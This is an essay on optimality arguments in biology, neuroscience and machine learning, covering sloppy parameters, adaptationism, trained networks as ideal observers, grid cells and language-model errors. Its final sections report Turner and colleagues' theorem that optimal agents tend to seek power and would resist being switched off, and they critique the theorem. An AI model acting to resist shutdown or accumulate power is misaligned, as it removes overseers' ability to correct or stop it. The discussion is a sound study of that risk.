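Bauer and colleagues argue that variation between animals should not be treated as evidence against optimality, because many parameters can change a great deal with little effect on performance. Biologists have often treated it as such evidence, reasoning that if evolution had tuned the number of each kind of protein in a neuron to its best value, different animals should have about the same numbers, which they often don't.

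Near an optimum, performance falls with the square of the distance from it, but much faster in some directions than in others. Each direction is a combination of parameters, such as more of one protein together with less of another. If K combinations affect performance independently, performance is about

best possible − ½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … + λ_K x_K²),

where each x is the distance from the optimum along one combination and each λ is the stiffness of that combination. In a small circuit that controls a crab's feeding rhythm, which has twenty parameters, the stiffest combination was about 10¹⁰ times as stiff as the softest. Because of the square, the softest can vary 100,000 times as much at the same cost.

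Bauer and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet20, an image network with about 270,000 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly. The fit was highly sensitive to only about ten combinations of weights, the same as the number of classes, and its sensitivity to the rest fell gradually towards zero with no clear lower limit.

A large number of weights doesn't guarantee this. When the researchers gave the training images random labels, the network again learned to match every label, but this time training increased the number of moderately and very stiff combinations. Both networks were optimal in the sense that they fitted their training sets perfectly, but the second had learned nothing that would help with new images.

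They also calculated how much variation is compatible with good performance in general. If parameters vary as much as they can for a given average performance, the average loss of performance is

(KΛ/4πe) e^(2S/K),

where Λ is the geometric mean of the stiffnesses and S is the entropy, a measure of the total variation. If each combination is softer than the one before by a constant factor, Λ shrinks exponentially as parameters are added. With enough parameters, the average loss can then be as small as we like even though S/K, the variation per parameter, stays the same.

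Large differences between the weights of two trained networks are therefore no evidence that either is far from optimal. Near-optimal performance constrains only the stiff combinations of weights, so it is no evidence that training tuned every weight. Engineers can't assume that the rest of the network can be deleted, because soft directions are usually combinations of many parts. Bauer and colleagues note that a soft direction in the genetic network of a fly embryo doesn't imply that the fly could do without one of the genes. A direction that is soft for the training loss may also be stiff for another measure, such as how easily someone can open the skull's mouth.

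### Spandrels and the test of adaptationism

In a 1979 paper that introduced the spandrels of San Marco, Gould and Lewontin attacked what they called the Panglossian paradigm, after the professor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. They complained that biologists divide an organism into separate traits and tell a story about what each one is for. If the story fails, the biologists try another, and if the trait looks imperfect, they call it a compromise between competing demands, so no observation could count against the view that traits are adaptations. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to take other explanations seriously, including chance, history, and the constraints of body plans and development. The dispute was already old when they wrote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

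Bialek treats Gould and Lewontin's argument as a caution rather than an objection to optimality principles. He notes that it contains no equations and almost no numbers, and that nobody could calculate a prediction from the view that the spandrels exist to hold the pictures. The insect eye and the fly's motion neuron are different because we can calculate the limit on their performance, and the measurements could have disagreed with it. His reply is convincing in those cases, but few traits have been tested this way, so we can't infer from it how often adaptive explanations are right.

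Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, tried to make adaptationism testable. They distinguished the claim that natural selection had some influence on a trait, the stronger claim that it was an important influence, and the claim that a model containing only selection predicts the trait accurately. They define adaptationism as the view that the third claim is true of most traits above the molecular level. To test it, biologists would build such a model for each of many traits, compare its predictions with measurements, and count how often they agree.

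Selection can be powerful without having brought a trait to its optimum. Orzack and Sober (2010), in *Adaptationism, Optimality Models, and Tests of Adaptive Scenarios*, distinguish the claim that a trait is optimal from the claim that selection is the strongest force acting on it and that the population has plenty of genetic variation for it. A population that meets both conditions may still be evolving toward the best value.

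Biologists have tested optimality models against the sex ratios of fig wasps. When a few mothers lay their eggs in the same fig and the offspring mate there, brothers compete with each other for mates, so each mother does better with fewer sons. In the simplest model with n mothers, the best proportion of sons is (n − 1)/2n, which is 25% for two mothers and 40% for five. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes work by Herre, Machado and West, who found that such models predict the general pattern but seldom the exact proportions. By Orzack and Sober's standard, most of these cases would count against adaptationism. But a wrong assumption in the model, such as how many mothers use each fig, could produce the same mismatch. Herre and colleagues therefore argue that biologists have to test the assumptions too.

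Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, call both Orzack and Sober's hypothesis and their test seriously flawed. Any such count also needs a representative sample of traits, which is difficult because it isn't clear what the full list of traits would be. Biologists can also use optimality models without taking a side on adaptationism. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* describes a "weak" use, in which the model is meant to represent only the role of selection. A mismatch with the measured trait might then just mean that something else mattered as well.

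### Optimal by which criterion

Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, accepts that many parts of the nervous system are close to optimal for some simple criterion, but doubts that this explains much unless the criterion and the alternatives are clear. Evolution tends to improve organisms in small steps from where they are, which leads at most to an optimum for that particular history. He compares explanations based on optimality to saying that rich people are rich because they want to be, which explains nothing because poor people want to be rich too.

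In 1975, Alan Hodgkin calculated how densely sodium channels should be packed in the squid's giant axon, the nerve fibre that triggers its escape, to make signals travel as fast as possible. His answer had the same order of magnitude as the actual density. Speed is a sensible criterion here, because a squid that escapes slowly is more likely to be eaten. Hodgkin also noted that the maximum is flat, so a squid's channel density could be far from the optimum with little loss of speed. This makes the agreement less impressive.

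The same prediction works less well for other nerve fibres. Hodgkin suggested that speed matters less in those fibres, and Brette adds that saving energy is probably more important for neurons that fire often. This is plausible, since a squid's giant axon fires only a few times a minute on average. However, Gould and Lewontin complained about this kind of change in criterion. As Kim points out, we can always save the assumption of optimality by supposing that we haven't found the right criterion yet. A new criterion therefore needs separate evidence, such as a measured difference in how often the fibres fire.

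Even when a system's general purpose is well established, the criterion for optimality can remain open. Many theories assume that sensory neurons should encode the world efficiently, but *Bayesian efficient coding* shows that the best code can change greatly with the loss function used to score errors. For one loss, some optimal codes increase the correlations between neurons, whereas the classic theory favours removing them. Researchers can also train a network on an animal's task and look for the animal's features in the trained network, as *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* proposes.

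Another common objection is that organisms only have to be good enough. Brette finds this objection weak if it means that selection ignores small inefficiencies. A wasteful signal in one rarely used nerve may do a squid almost no harm, but the genes involved affect many other nerves, so selection can still act on them.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Selection has little effect on sufficiently small advantages, however, because chance also affects which genes spread. Kim explains that this random drift has a strength of about 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size (roughly, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population with the same amount of drift). If one version of a gene has an advantage s over another, a mutation to the better version is e^(2Nₑs) times as likely to take over the population as a mutation to the worse one. For vertebrates, Nₑ is typically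 between 10,000 and 100,000. With Nₑ = 10,000, the ratio is almost 500 million for an advantage of one in a thousand, but only about 1.2 for an advantage of one in 100,000.

Kim argues that drift matters most for traits only distantly related to survival, such as the exact mix of proteins in a neuron, and least for traits such as the signals that guide behaviour. This fits well with Bauer and colleagues' results. Drift can move an animal a long way along the soft directions without affecting how well its neurons work.

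Gradient descent has no fixed threshold of this kind. Random batches of examples add noise, but engineers can reduce it with larger batches or smaller steps. The intermediate networks also don't have to work well, whereas every ancestor of a living animal had to work well enough to reproduce. These differences make the forward inference somewhat safer for networks than for organisms, but it can still fail because training can stall on a nearly flat part of the loss, as it did in the network that multiplied ten weights.

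Engineers also know the training objective, so they avoid much of Brette's problem of guessing the criterion. But training tests only what the objective measures, so a network can have any fault that doesn't raise its training loss. Natural selection acts on the whole animal, so one with excellent eyes and a failing heart leaves few descendants.

### What comparisons with rivals can show

When we can't calculate the best possible performance, we can still compare a system with alternatives. As with trained networks, if an alternative does better with the same information and resources, the system isn't optimal, but a system that outperforms every known alternative may still fall short of the optimum. In the insect example, a lens 0.03 mm wide produces less blur than any lens of 0.04 mm or more, but comparing it with those lenses wouldn't reveal that its blur is still about 4% above the calculated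 minimum.

AI Impacts' *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) set out a plan to compare engineering with evolution on problems such as flying, pumping blood and detecting light. For each problem, the organisation wanted to record how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's best performance to matching it and then doubling it, and how much energy or mass their designs used. The post reported no results. A reader commented that organisms, unlike engineered designs, have to assemble themselves, reproduce, and run on whatever food they can find.

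Because of these constraints, it is often hard to say what it proves when an engineered device outperforms an organism. An airliner flies faster than any bird, but it doesn't have to grow from an egg. The camera that de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues built measured motion more precisely than a fly's eye because it collects far more light, but it is also much bigger than a fly, so it doesn't show that the fly's eye could be better. A comparison between organisms can be fairer. Vertebrate retinas have a blind spot, and Kim notes that invertebrate retinas, which face the other way, have none. A better design clearly exists on that one criterion, although vertebrates may have been unable to evolve it through small changes.

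Learned systems have won many direct contests against evolved ones. Go programs' wins against the best human players proved that people played imperfectly, but the ring strategy showed that these wins did not prove the programs were close to perfect.

Brains seem to have a large advantage in how little data they need. A common estimate is that a 13-year-old has encountered at most about 100 million words. The language model with 70 billion weights that Hoffmann and colleagues described in 2022 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, and many later models have used more. The table compares the two, using rough calculations for the energy:

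| | Person aged 13 | Language model, 70 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words encountered while learning | up to 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Energy used while learning | 2.3 MWh | about 540 MWh |
| Energy per word produced | 8 joules | at least 0.6 joules |

The figures for the person assume that the brain runs on 20 watts and that speech runs at 150 words a minute. Those for the model assume six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token, two per weight for each token it produces, and chips that do 3 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, which is plausible for the early 2020s. Chips usually run less efficiently when producing text than in training, so the estimate of the energy the model uses to produce text could easily be several times too low.

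On these assumptions, the model learned from about 10,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old and used more than 200 times as much energy to do so, but it may need less energy than a brain for each word it produces. Neither comparison is like for like, because the brain also uses energy for seeing, moving and everything else it does, and its total leaves out the evolution that shaped it. The model also learned about far more subjects than any 13-year-old knows.

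The difference in data proves that a system with a human brain, a body and other people to talk to can learn to use language well from about 100 million words. A better training method might not be able to do the same from text alone, because a child receives a great deal of information that isn't in the text. It would be fairer to compare a language model with another network that starts from random weights, is trained on the same text and predicts new text better.

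## Trained networks as substitutes for the optimal observer in brain science

Barlow could calculate the best lens for an insect's eye because the optics are simple, but nobody can calculate the best way to recognise a friend's voice at a party. The ideal observer for a perceptual task is the statistically best solution, given the information available at some stage of the senses. To derive it, researchers need to know how likely every possible sound or image is. They can specify this for pure tones in a laboratory, but not for voices, traffic and music. Some neuroscientists therefore train a network on the real task and use it in place of the ideal observer.

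### The "why" argument

*Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) describes how trained networks can help explain why brains work as they do. Researchers train a network on something people do and check whether it shows the same quirks as people. If it does, and networks trained on other tasks don't, the quirks probably result from optimisation for that task.

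For example, people find upside-down faces much harder to recognise than upright ones. This might be a peculiarity of the human brain, or it might happen to any system that gets good at telling upright faces apart. Suppose a network trained on faces also does badly when they are upside down, but a network with the same architecture trained on cars and chairs does well on upside-down faces. That would suggest the effect comes from learning to tell upright faces apart. Without the second network, the effect could also come from the architecture, or from training on upright pictures of any kind.

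This contrast would show that training on faces is enough to produce the effect in one kind of network. To conclude that the same thing happened in people, we also need a reason to expect brains and networks to solve the task in similar ways.

### Do hard tasks have few solutions?

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, offer such a reason. They call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. Fewer systems can then do A, so any two that can are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle and admit that it is a tautology. They compare, for example, sorting photographs into 1,000 categories with telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background. A huge variety of networks could do the second task, some just by counting dark pixels.

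They argue that recognising objects is hard enough for the principle to matter. Networks trained only to classify photographs, with no data from neurons, predict the responses of neurons in several areas of the monkey visual cortex. Untrained networks, the wrong layers of trained networks, and models that were simply given the right category for each image all predicted the responses less well. The models given the category do the task perfectly, but they don't have to work it out from pixels, as a brain has to from light. A trained network does, so it can be a better model of the animal even though it makes mistakes.

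The tautology, however, is only about the number of solutions. If 400 out of 1,000 possible designs can do an easy task and ten can do a hard one, the ten could be near-copies of each other or two groups of five with nothing in common. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks drew the same picture with very different mechanisms. The definition of "harder" also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked, since a system that recognises faces may be unable to locate sounds, and vice versa.

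Cao and Yamins accept that the principle is a heuristic that sometimes fails. Several good solutions may have been possible, and history would then have determined which one evolved. They also recommend using networks just large enough for the task, because networks with spare capacity can solve it in more ways.

### When the network has to be near-optimal

The face example doesn't require a near-optimal network, only pressure towards better performance. A network that recognises 80% of upright faces when the best possible system would recognise 95% can still show that training on faces produces the effect. The main worry would be that the effect is a flaw that disappears as networks improve. Researchers can look for this by testing networks at several stages of training.

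Other conclusions depend more heavily on the quality of the network. Networks without a certain kind of information might fail at a task only because they were poorly trained, so their failure alone doesn't show that people must use that information. If we use a network's score to calculate how efficient people are, any gap between the network and the optimum makes people look more efficient than they are.

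### Spike timing in a simulated ear

Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, used trained networks to study how much the brain uses the timing of electrical pulses, called spikes, in the auditory nerve, as opposed to how often each nerve fibre fires. This is an old question, and researchers still disagree about it. The fibres spike in step with the pressure oscillations of a sound, which is called phase locking. In mammals it works up to about 3,000 to 5,000 oscillations per second (Hz). Spike timing is hard to remove from a living nerve but easy to remove in a simulation.

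Their simulated ear turns a sound into the spikes of 32,000 nerve fibres. A filter sets the frequency above which phase locking fades, and they tried limits of 3,000, 1,000, 320 and 50 Hz. The highest limit resembles measurements from animals, while the lowest removes nearly all the fine timing in natural sounds. Changing the limit barely affects average firing rates.

For each limit, they trained separate networks to locate natural sounds and to recognise 794 words and 433 voices, all in noise. For each task they used the ten best architectures from earlier large random searches and averaged the results. Without fitting the networks to human data, they then put them through a series of hearing experiments and compared the results with people's.

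| Task | Effect of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Limits with the most human-like results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locating sounds | Average error rises by 6.4° | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising voices | Accuracy falls by 10.5% | 320 Hz and above |
| Recognising words | Accuracy falls by 2.1% | 320 Hz and above |

In each task, the networks became more human-like over roughly the range where better timing improved their performance. Sound localisation did not improve above 1,000 Hz, and voice recognition improved mostly between 50 and 320 Hz. We would expect this if the brain uses precise timing where it helps.

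A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier, and people use this delay to locate it. But they can't detect the delay in tones above about 1,500 Hz, even though the nerve probably carries precise timing at higher frequencies. The results for sound location also suggest why. The networks with the 3,000 Hz limit could detect delays of about 20 microseconds in tones up to 2,500 Hz, but they located natural sounds no better than the networks with the 1,000 Hz limit.

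Saddler and McDermott then changed the networks to process each ear's signal in separate early layers, which lost some of the timing, before comparing the two. The new networks no longer had superhuman sensitivity to delays, but they located natural sounds about as well as before. Evolution may therefore have had little reason to preserve fast timing up to the point where the brain compares the two ears' signals. This explanation assumes the networks could exploit fast timing if it were useful, but Saddler and McDermott acknowledge that better networks might have benefited more from it.

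Their results for altered voices are less open to this objection. People find a familiar voice harder to recognise if its pitch changes, and so did the networks with precise timing. The networks with the 50 Hz limit were less affected than people. Poor training could easily explain worse overall performance, but it less naturally explains unusual robustness to one particular change. More likely, the networks with precise timing learned to rely on pitch, while the others had to use other cues.

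A network trained only on the task being studied could give a misleading explanation of how people do it, because a brain has other tasks too. Saddler and McDermott replaced the fine detail of speech with steady tones, which made words harder for their networks to recognise in noise, as it does for people. The effect was 5.8 decibels in networks trained on both words and voices, but only 4.1 decibels in networks trained on words alone. People's strategy for recognising words may therefore depend partly on the need to recognise voices.

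### Checks against known optima

Saddler and McDermott tested whether trained networks can stand in for ideal observers, using a task whose optimum was already known. The task is to tell apart two pure tones, each a fifth of a second long. One ideal observer uses only average firing rates, and another also uses spike timing. Saddler and McDermott trained 120 architectures and kept the best ten. With the 50 Hz limit, the networks came close to the rate-only observer, and with the 3,000 Hz limit they came close to the one that also uses timing. The two intermediate limits gave results in between.

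This is good evidence that the networks can extract nearly all the useful timing information from a simple sound, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for voices in a noisy street, which vary in far more ways. Saddler and McDermott call the networks for real-world tasks "almost surely not fully optimal". Averaging over ten architectures makes the results less likely to depend on a quirk of one, but all ten are convolutional networks trained by gradient descent, so they could share a weakness.

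Both ideal observers are also much better than people at telling tones apart, presumably because people have rarely needed this skill. A network that is near-optimal for a laboratory task can therefore be a poor model of a person.

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, had earlier trained small networks on nine perceptual tasks for which optimal performance can be computed. One task is to combine two noisy cues about the same quantity, such as the size of an object judged by sight and by touch. If the cues' errors are independent and have variances of 1 and 4, the best estimate weights the cues by 0.8 and 0.2 and has an error variance of 0.8. A simple average has an error variance of 1.25, so its typical error is 25% larger. If the cues are equally reliable, the simple average is optimal, so matching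 the optimum would not be evidence that a network takes reliability into account.

The networks received the simulated responses of noisy neurons and, after each trial, the right answer. They received no explicit information about how reliable the cues were. They came close to the optimum in all nine tasks. In one test, a network trained on only 50 examples, all with equally reliable cues, had a typical error within 11% of the optimum across conditions that included cues of very unequal reliability. As a control, Orhan and Ma left the first layer of weights at random values and trained only the output layer. The typical error in combining cues was then more than twice the optimum, so good performance on this task depends on training the whole network.

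They also compared a network with a monkey learning to sort stimuli into two categories. They chose the network's learning rate to fit the monkey's progress, so the similar learning curves are not very surprising. The networks also tended to pass through the same two suboptimal strategies as the monkey, in the same order, which is better evidence of similar learning. The network is useful here because it hasn't yet reached the optimum. The same approach failed for people, who consistently did better than the networks, perhaps because the experimenters had explained the task to them first.

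### What an efficiency figure measures

In *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, Zhu and Baldwin (2026) used networks to measure how efficiently people recognise distorted letters. The measurement depends on how close the networks are to the optimum.

Zhu and Baldwin asked twenty people to identify the letters o, m, d and z under three kinds of distortion. The first was ordinary visual noise. For the other two, they built each letter from small striped patches and randomly shifted either the patches or the smaller parts that make up each patch, to imitate imprecise wiring at different stages of the visual system. For each person and distortion, they found the threshold at which the person named 62% of the letters correctly (guessing would give 25%).

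Nobody has derived an ideal observer for letters with shifted patches or parts, so the researchers compared people with networks. They tried 100 random architectures for each distortion, kept the best 20, and added four well-known networks already trained to classify photographs. The first two numeric columns in the table give the human threshold as a percentage of the network threshold. The last column gives the percentage of patches the networks needed to match human performance.

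| Distortion | Compared with the average model | Compared with the best network | Patches needed to match people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 51% | 29% | 4% |
| Shifted patches | 13% | 10% | about 4% |
| Shifted parts | 9% | 7% | 18% |

The 51% means that people tolerated about half as much noise, measured by contrast, as the models did on average. It doesn't mean that people used half the information or got half the letters right. The best network tolerated roughly 1.8 times as much noise as the average model, so the average model can't be near-optimal. Even the 29% is best read as an upper limit on people's efficiency, because an ideal observer would tolerate at least as much noise as the best network, apart from sampling error.

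The percentages also depend on the scale used. Ideal-observer studies often compare energies, which are proportional to the square of contrast. On that scale, 51% becomes about 26%, and 29% becomes about 8%. Zhu and Baldwin note that their figures are well above the 10% that Pelli and colleagues found in a similar task. If that 10% is a ratio of energies, the best-network figure of about 8% is close to it.

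To validate the networks, Zhu and Baldwin compared them with template matching, which multiplies the noisy image by each clean letter, pixel by pixel, and picks the best match. This is the ideal observer for letters in white noise, and they expected it to be optimal for their noise too. They found no significant difference between its threshold and those of the 20 networks (U = 19, p = 0.19), and concluded that the networks had approximately reached the optimum.

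These figures are exactly what a comparison of one template-matching threshold with 20 network thresholds would give. If that was the comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, so the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 significance level even if every network had done far worse than template matching. A U of 19 would also mean that 19 of the 20 networks fell on the same side of the template-matching threshold. The test therefore provides almost no evidence that the networks are near-optimal.

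The size of the training set is a further reason for doubt. For each distortion, Zhu and Baldwin generated 1,200 images and trained the networks on 840 of them (70%). Because a program makes these images, they could have generated far more, and the networks might well have improved.

All of this could reverse the comparison between the two kinds of shift. People look slightly more efficient when the patches move than when the parts move, with thresholds that are 10% and 7% of the best network's. But if the best network tolerated 60% as much shifting of patches as an ideal observer, and 90% as much shifting of parts, people's true efficiencies would be 6% for patches and 6.3% for parts.

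The order reverses in the last column of the table, which requires no such assumption. The networks needed 18% of the patches to match people when the parts moved, compared with about 4% when whole patches moved. By this measure, people cope better with shifted parts. Zhu and Baldwin interpret the difference as a clue to how the brain handles the two distortions. Because the order depends on the measure, their experiment gives no single answer to which distortion people handle more efficiently.

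### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that each fire at many places in an animal's surroundings, and these places form a triangular lattice. Place cells, found nearby in the brain, typically fire in one place. A popular idea is that grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about what grid cells are for, two early results suggested that recurrent networks trained on path integration could model grid cells. This looked like a success for the "why" argument, because the networks were trained to navigate and seemed to develop units like grid cells without being trained to produce them.

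Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disagreed in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*. They trained networks with many different settings and found that the networks almost always learned path integration but almost never developed grid-like units. Those units appeared only with carefully chosen training targets, and even then they lacked key properties of real grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had obtained the grids by choosing details that would produce them.

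The targets the network has to reproduce are the responses of simulated place cells. In the simplest version, each response is a smooth bump centred on one location. In another, a shallow dip surrounds the bump. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) tested both with a different kind of network. With plain bumps, the network did path integration just as accurately, but the hexagonal pattern disappeared. Grid cells also appeared in a version of the model that couldn't do path integration. In these models, path integration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for grid cells.

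By the contrast test, this counts against path integration as the explanation. The review defends the more limited claim that path integration explains only why the axes of hexagonal grids line up. It argues that the need to represent position efficiently can produce the grids by itself, but with axes that point in different directions. If the network must also do path integration, the axes line up, as they do within a group of real grid cells.

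This is a better explanation than the original because it assigns each feature a separate cause, which researchers can remove to see what happens. But each extra requirement gives modellers another chance to pick whatever produces grids. Some requirements have independent support. For instance, several models need units whose activity can't be negative, and real neurons can't fire at a negative rate. The dip around each place cell needs similar support from recordings in animals. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) examined one theory that tries to justify such choices and concluded that real grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

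Place cells seem to be much less sensitive than grid cells to the details of the model. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), place cells emerged under nearly all settings, whereas one change to the model cut the number of grid cells from 58 to 3. The place cells are therefore a more reliable result, but a trait that appears whatever researchers do can't help them work out which objective shaped the brain.

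Cao and Yamins could say that path integration is too easy a task to force networks into one solution. They may be right, but judging how constraining a task is by whether the networks resemble the brain would open the principle to Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adaptive stories. A better test would be to train many networks and measure how much they resemble each other before comparing them with the brain. If they differ widely, there is little reason to expect any of them to resemble the brain.

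### Philosophers' objections

Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* discusses the common complaint that a network model of the brain replaces one black box with another. A network trained to classify sounds may predict activity in the auditory system better than any hand-built model, but researchers then have two systems they don't understand. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues for a trade-off between how accurately a model predicts neural activity and how much it helps us understand it. Even written out in full, a trained network's equations would be too numerous and complicated to give much insight.

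Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that understanding a model is different from using it to understand something else. A model can be hard to understand and still be informative about the brain. In the hearing experiments, for example, Saddler and McDermott treated their networks as black boxes, but by changing the simulated ear and retraining the networks, they found a plausible reason why people can't use very fast timing differences between the ears. They didn't discover, or claim to have discovered, how neurons extract the timing. The black-box objection is therefore stronger against claims about how the brain works than against claims about why it works that way.

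Another worry, which Crook and Kästner attribute to Emily Sullivan, is harder to dismiss. She calls it link uncertainty, meaning doubt about how a model's internal structure relates to what the model is supposed to represent. The "why" argument has a similar weakness, because it is uncertain how well the training task matches whatever shaped the brain. Saddler and McDermott's networks, for example, located sounds that never moved and had to recognise only the middle word of each two-second clip. Cao and Yamins also assume that strong selection for the task shaped the trait, and they acknowledge that this is a form of adaptationism adopted for practical reasons.

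In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from asking whether networks explain vision in general. A network might explain how some neurons respond without explaining how people sort objects into categories. As an example, they cite a well-known criticism by Bowers and colleagues that networks rely too heavily on texture to classify images, which they regard as an objection to particular models and not to the whole approach. The objection is still serious for those models, because if a network can classify photographs accurately by texture while people rely more on shape, then the task has at least two good solutions, and we can't assume that the brain and the network have found the same one.

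## Predicting a network's behaviour from what its training rewards

Engineers, unlike neuroscientists, know which task shaped the system they are studying, so they can work out what a good solution looks like and use it to predict the system's behaviour. Some of these predictions hold only if the system is exactly optimal, while others require much weaker assumptions.

### Errors that come from predicting text

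In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted which mistakes language models would make from the fact that the models are trained mostly to predict the next word of Internet text. The paper compares these mistakes to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding it requires no knowledge of what people usually write. But by Bayes' rule, the probability of a sentence given the coded text is proportional to

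P(coded text | sentence) × P(sentence).

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second factor makes no difference. A model that has only partly learned the cipher can't rule out every wrong sentence, so the second factor affects its best guess. Suppose the coded letters fit "otters" ten times as well as "others", but "others" is 1,000 times as common in that kind of sentence. The best guess is then "others", by odds of 100 to 1. GPT-4 made this mistake when decoding a sentence about collaborating with otters. McCoy and colleagues predict that the model's errors should look as if it calculated the two factors, without claiming that it actually does this calculation.

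They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks: shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher, Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, swapping each article with the word before it, counting, forming acronyms, sorting, multiplication, applying a linear function, and recalling birthdays. To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, then shuffled the words. For acronyms, they compared common words with rare ones. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

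| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |

Of these tasks, the article task is the worst at isolating the effect of improbable answers, because its inputs become less probable along with its answers. Improbable inputs also lower accuracy, but usually by less than improbable answers do. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding sentences with a shift of 13 was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

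GPT-4 also did much better on common tasks than on rare ones. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which is no harder but appears much less often on the web. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways (82% and 80%). The argument predicts this similarity, whereas a difference would be expected if sorting backwards were simply harder.

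In one exception to the predicted pattern, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, although 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data contained a different mix of documents. They may be right, but Gould and Lewontin criticised this way of defending a hypothesis after a prediction fails, and testing the suggestion would require a model with known training data.

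### Reasoning models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did almost as well on the least probable answers as GPT-4 had on the most probable, but the gap between its own lowest and highest accuracy was no smaller than GPT-4's (45 percentage points, compared with 38).

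The effect of task frequency was harder to see because o1-preview got nearly everything right. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by starting every word with the letter i, the model again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also counted the tokens it used while reasoning. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters. For three of the five pairs of tasks, however, the token counts were almost the same.

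o1-preview dates from September 2024, so these results don't settle whether the effect persists in models from 2025 and 2026. The argument itself gives some reasons to expect a smaller effect. If developers devote more of a model's training to getting answers right, the pull of probable text should matter less. A model that runs a short program to decode a cipher avoids most of the problem, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, limit their claims to models that only process text. The test materials for the original study are public, so anyone could repeat it on a current model. A perfect score would not show that the effect had gone, though, since o1-preview showed it in its token counts even where its accuracy was close to 100%.

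### What most rewards favour

Text probability affects how imperfect models behave. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) reasoned instead from what a perfect agent would do. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy earns more reward.

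Suppose an agent can go left and shut down for good, or go right into a hallway that leads to rooms A and B, either of which it can stay in forever. Shutdown and the two rooms each give a fixed reward per step, and the agent maximises its average reward in the long run. We draw the three rewards at random between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down gets one of these rewards, which is ½ on average. An agent in the hallway can choose the better of two, which is ⅔ on average. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the best reward an agent can get from there, averaged over possible reward functions, so the hallway has more power than shutdown. Going right is also optimal two thirds of the time, because the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the three places.

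The theorem doesn't depend on drawing the rewards in this way. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to shutdown, room A and room B in six ways. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with room A's makes going right the best choice. Each arrangement that favours left can therefore be matched with its own arrangement that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. In this example, four favour right and two favour left. With 1,000 rooms on the right, only one arrangement in 1,001 would favour shutdown. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

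Turner and colleagues extrapolate that an agent that maximised its average reward would generally stop people from switching it off if it could. But the count gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, and designers don't choose rewards at random. If they give shutdown the highest reward, an optimal agent shuts down. The researchers acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but suspect that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also describe an environment where going through the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions, so optimal agents don't always tend to seek power.

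The proof covers only optimal policies in finite environments, and trained agents are rarely optimal in complicated environments. In the fork example, a small shortfall doesn't change much. If the agent only has to earn 90% of the best possible reward, it must go right in 60% of draws, must go left in 27%, and can do either in the remaining 13%. A bigger problem is that a trained agent may not choose its actions based on reward at all.

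### Reward as a cause and as a goal

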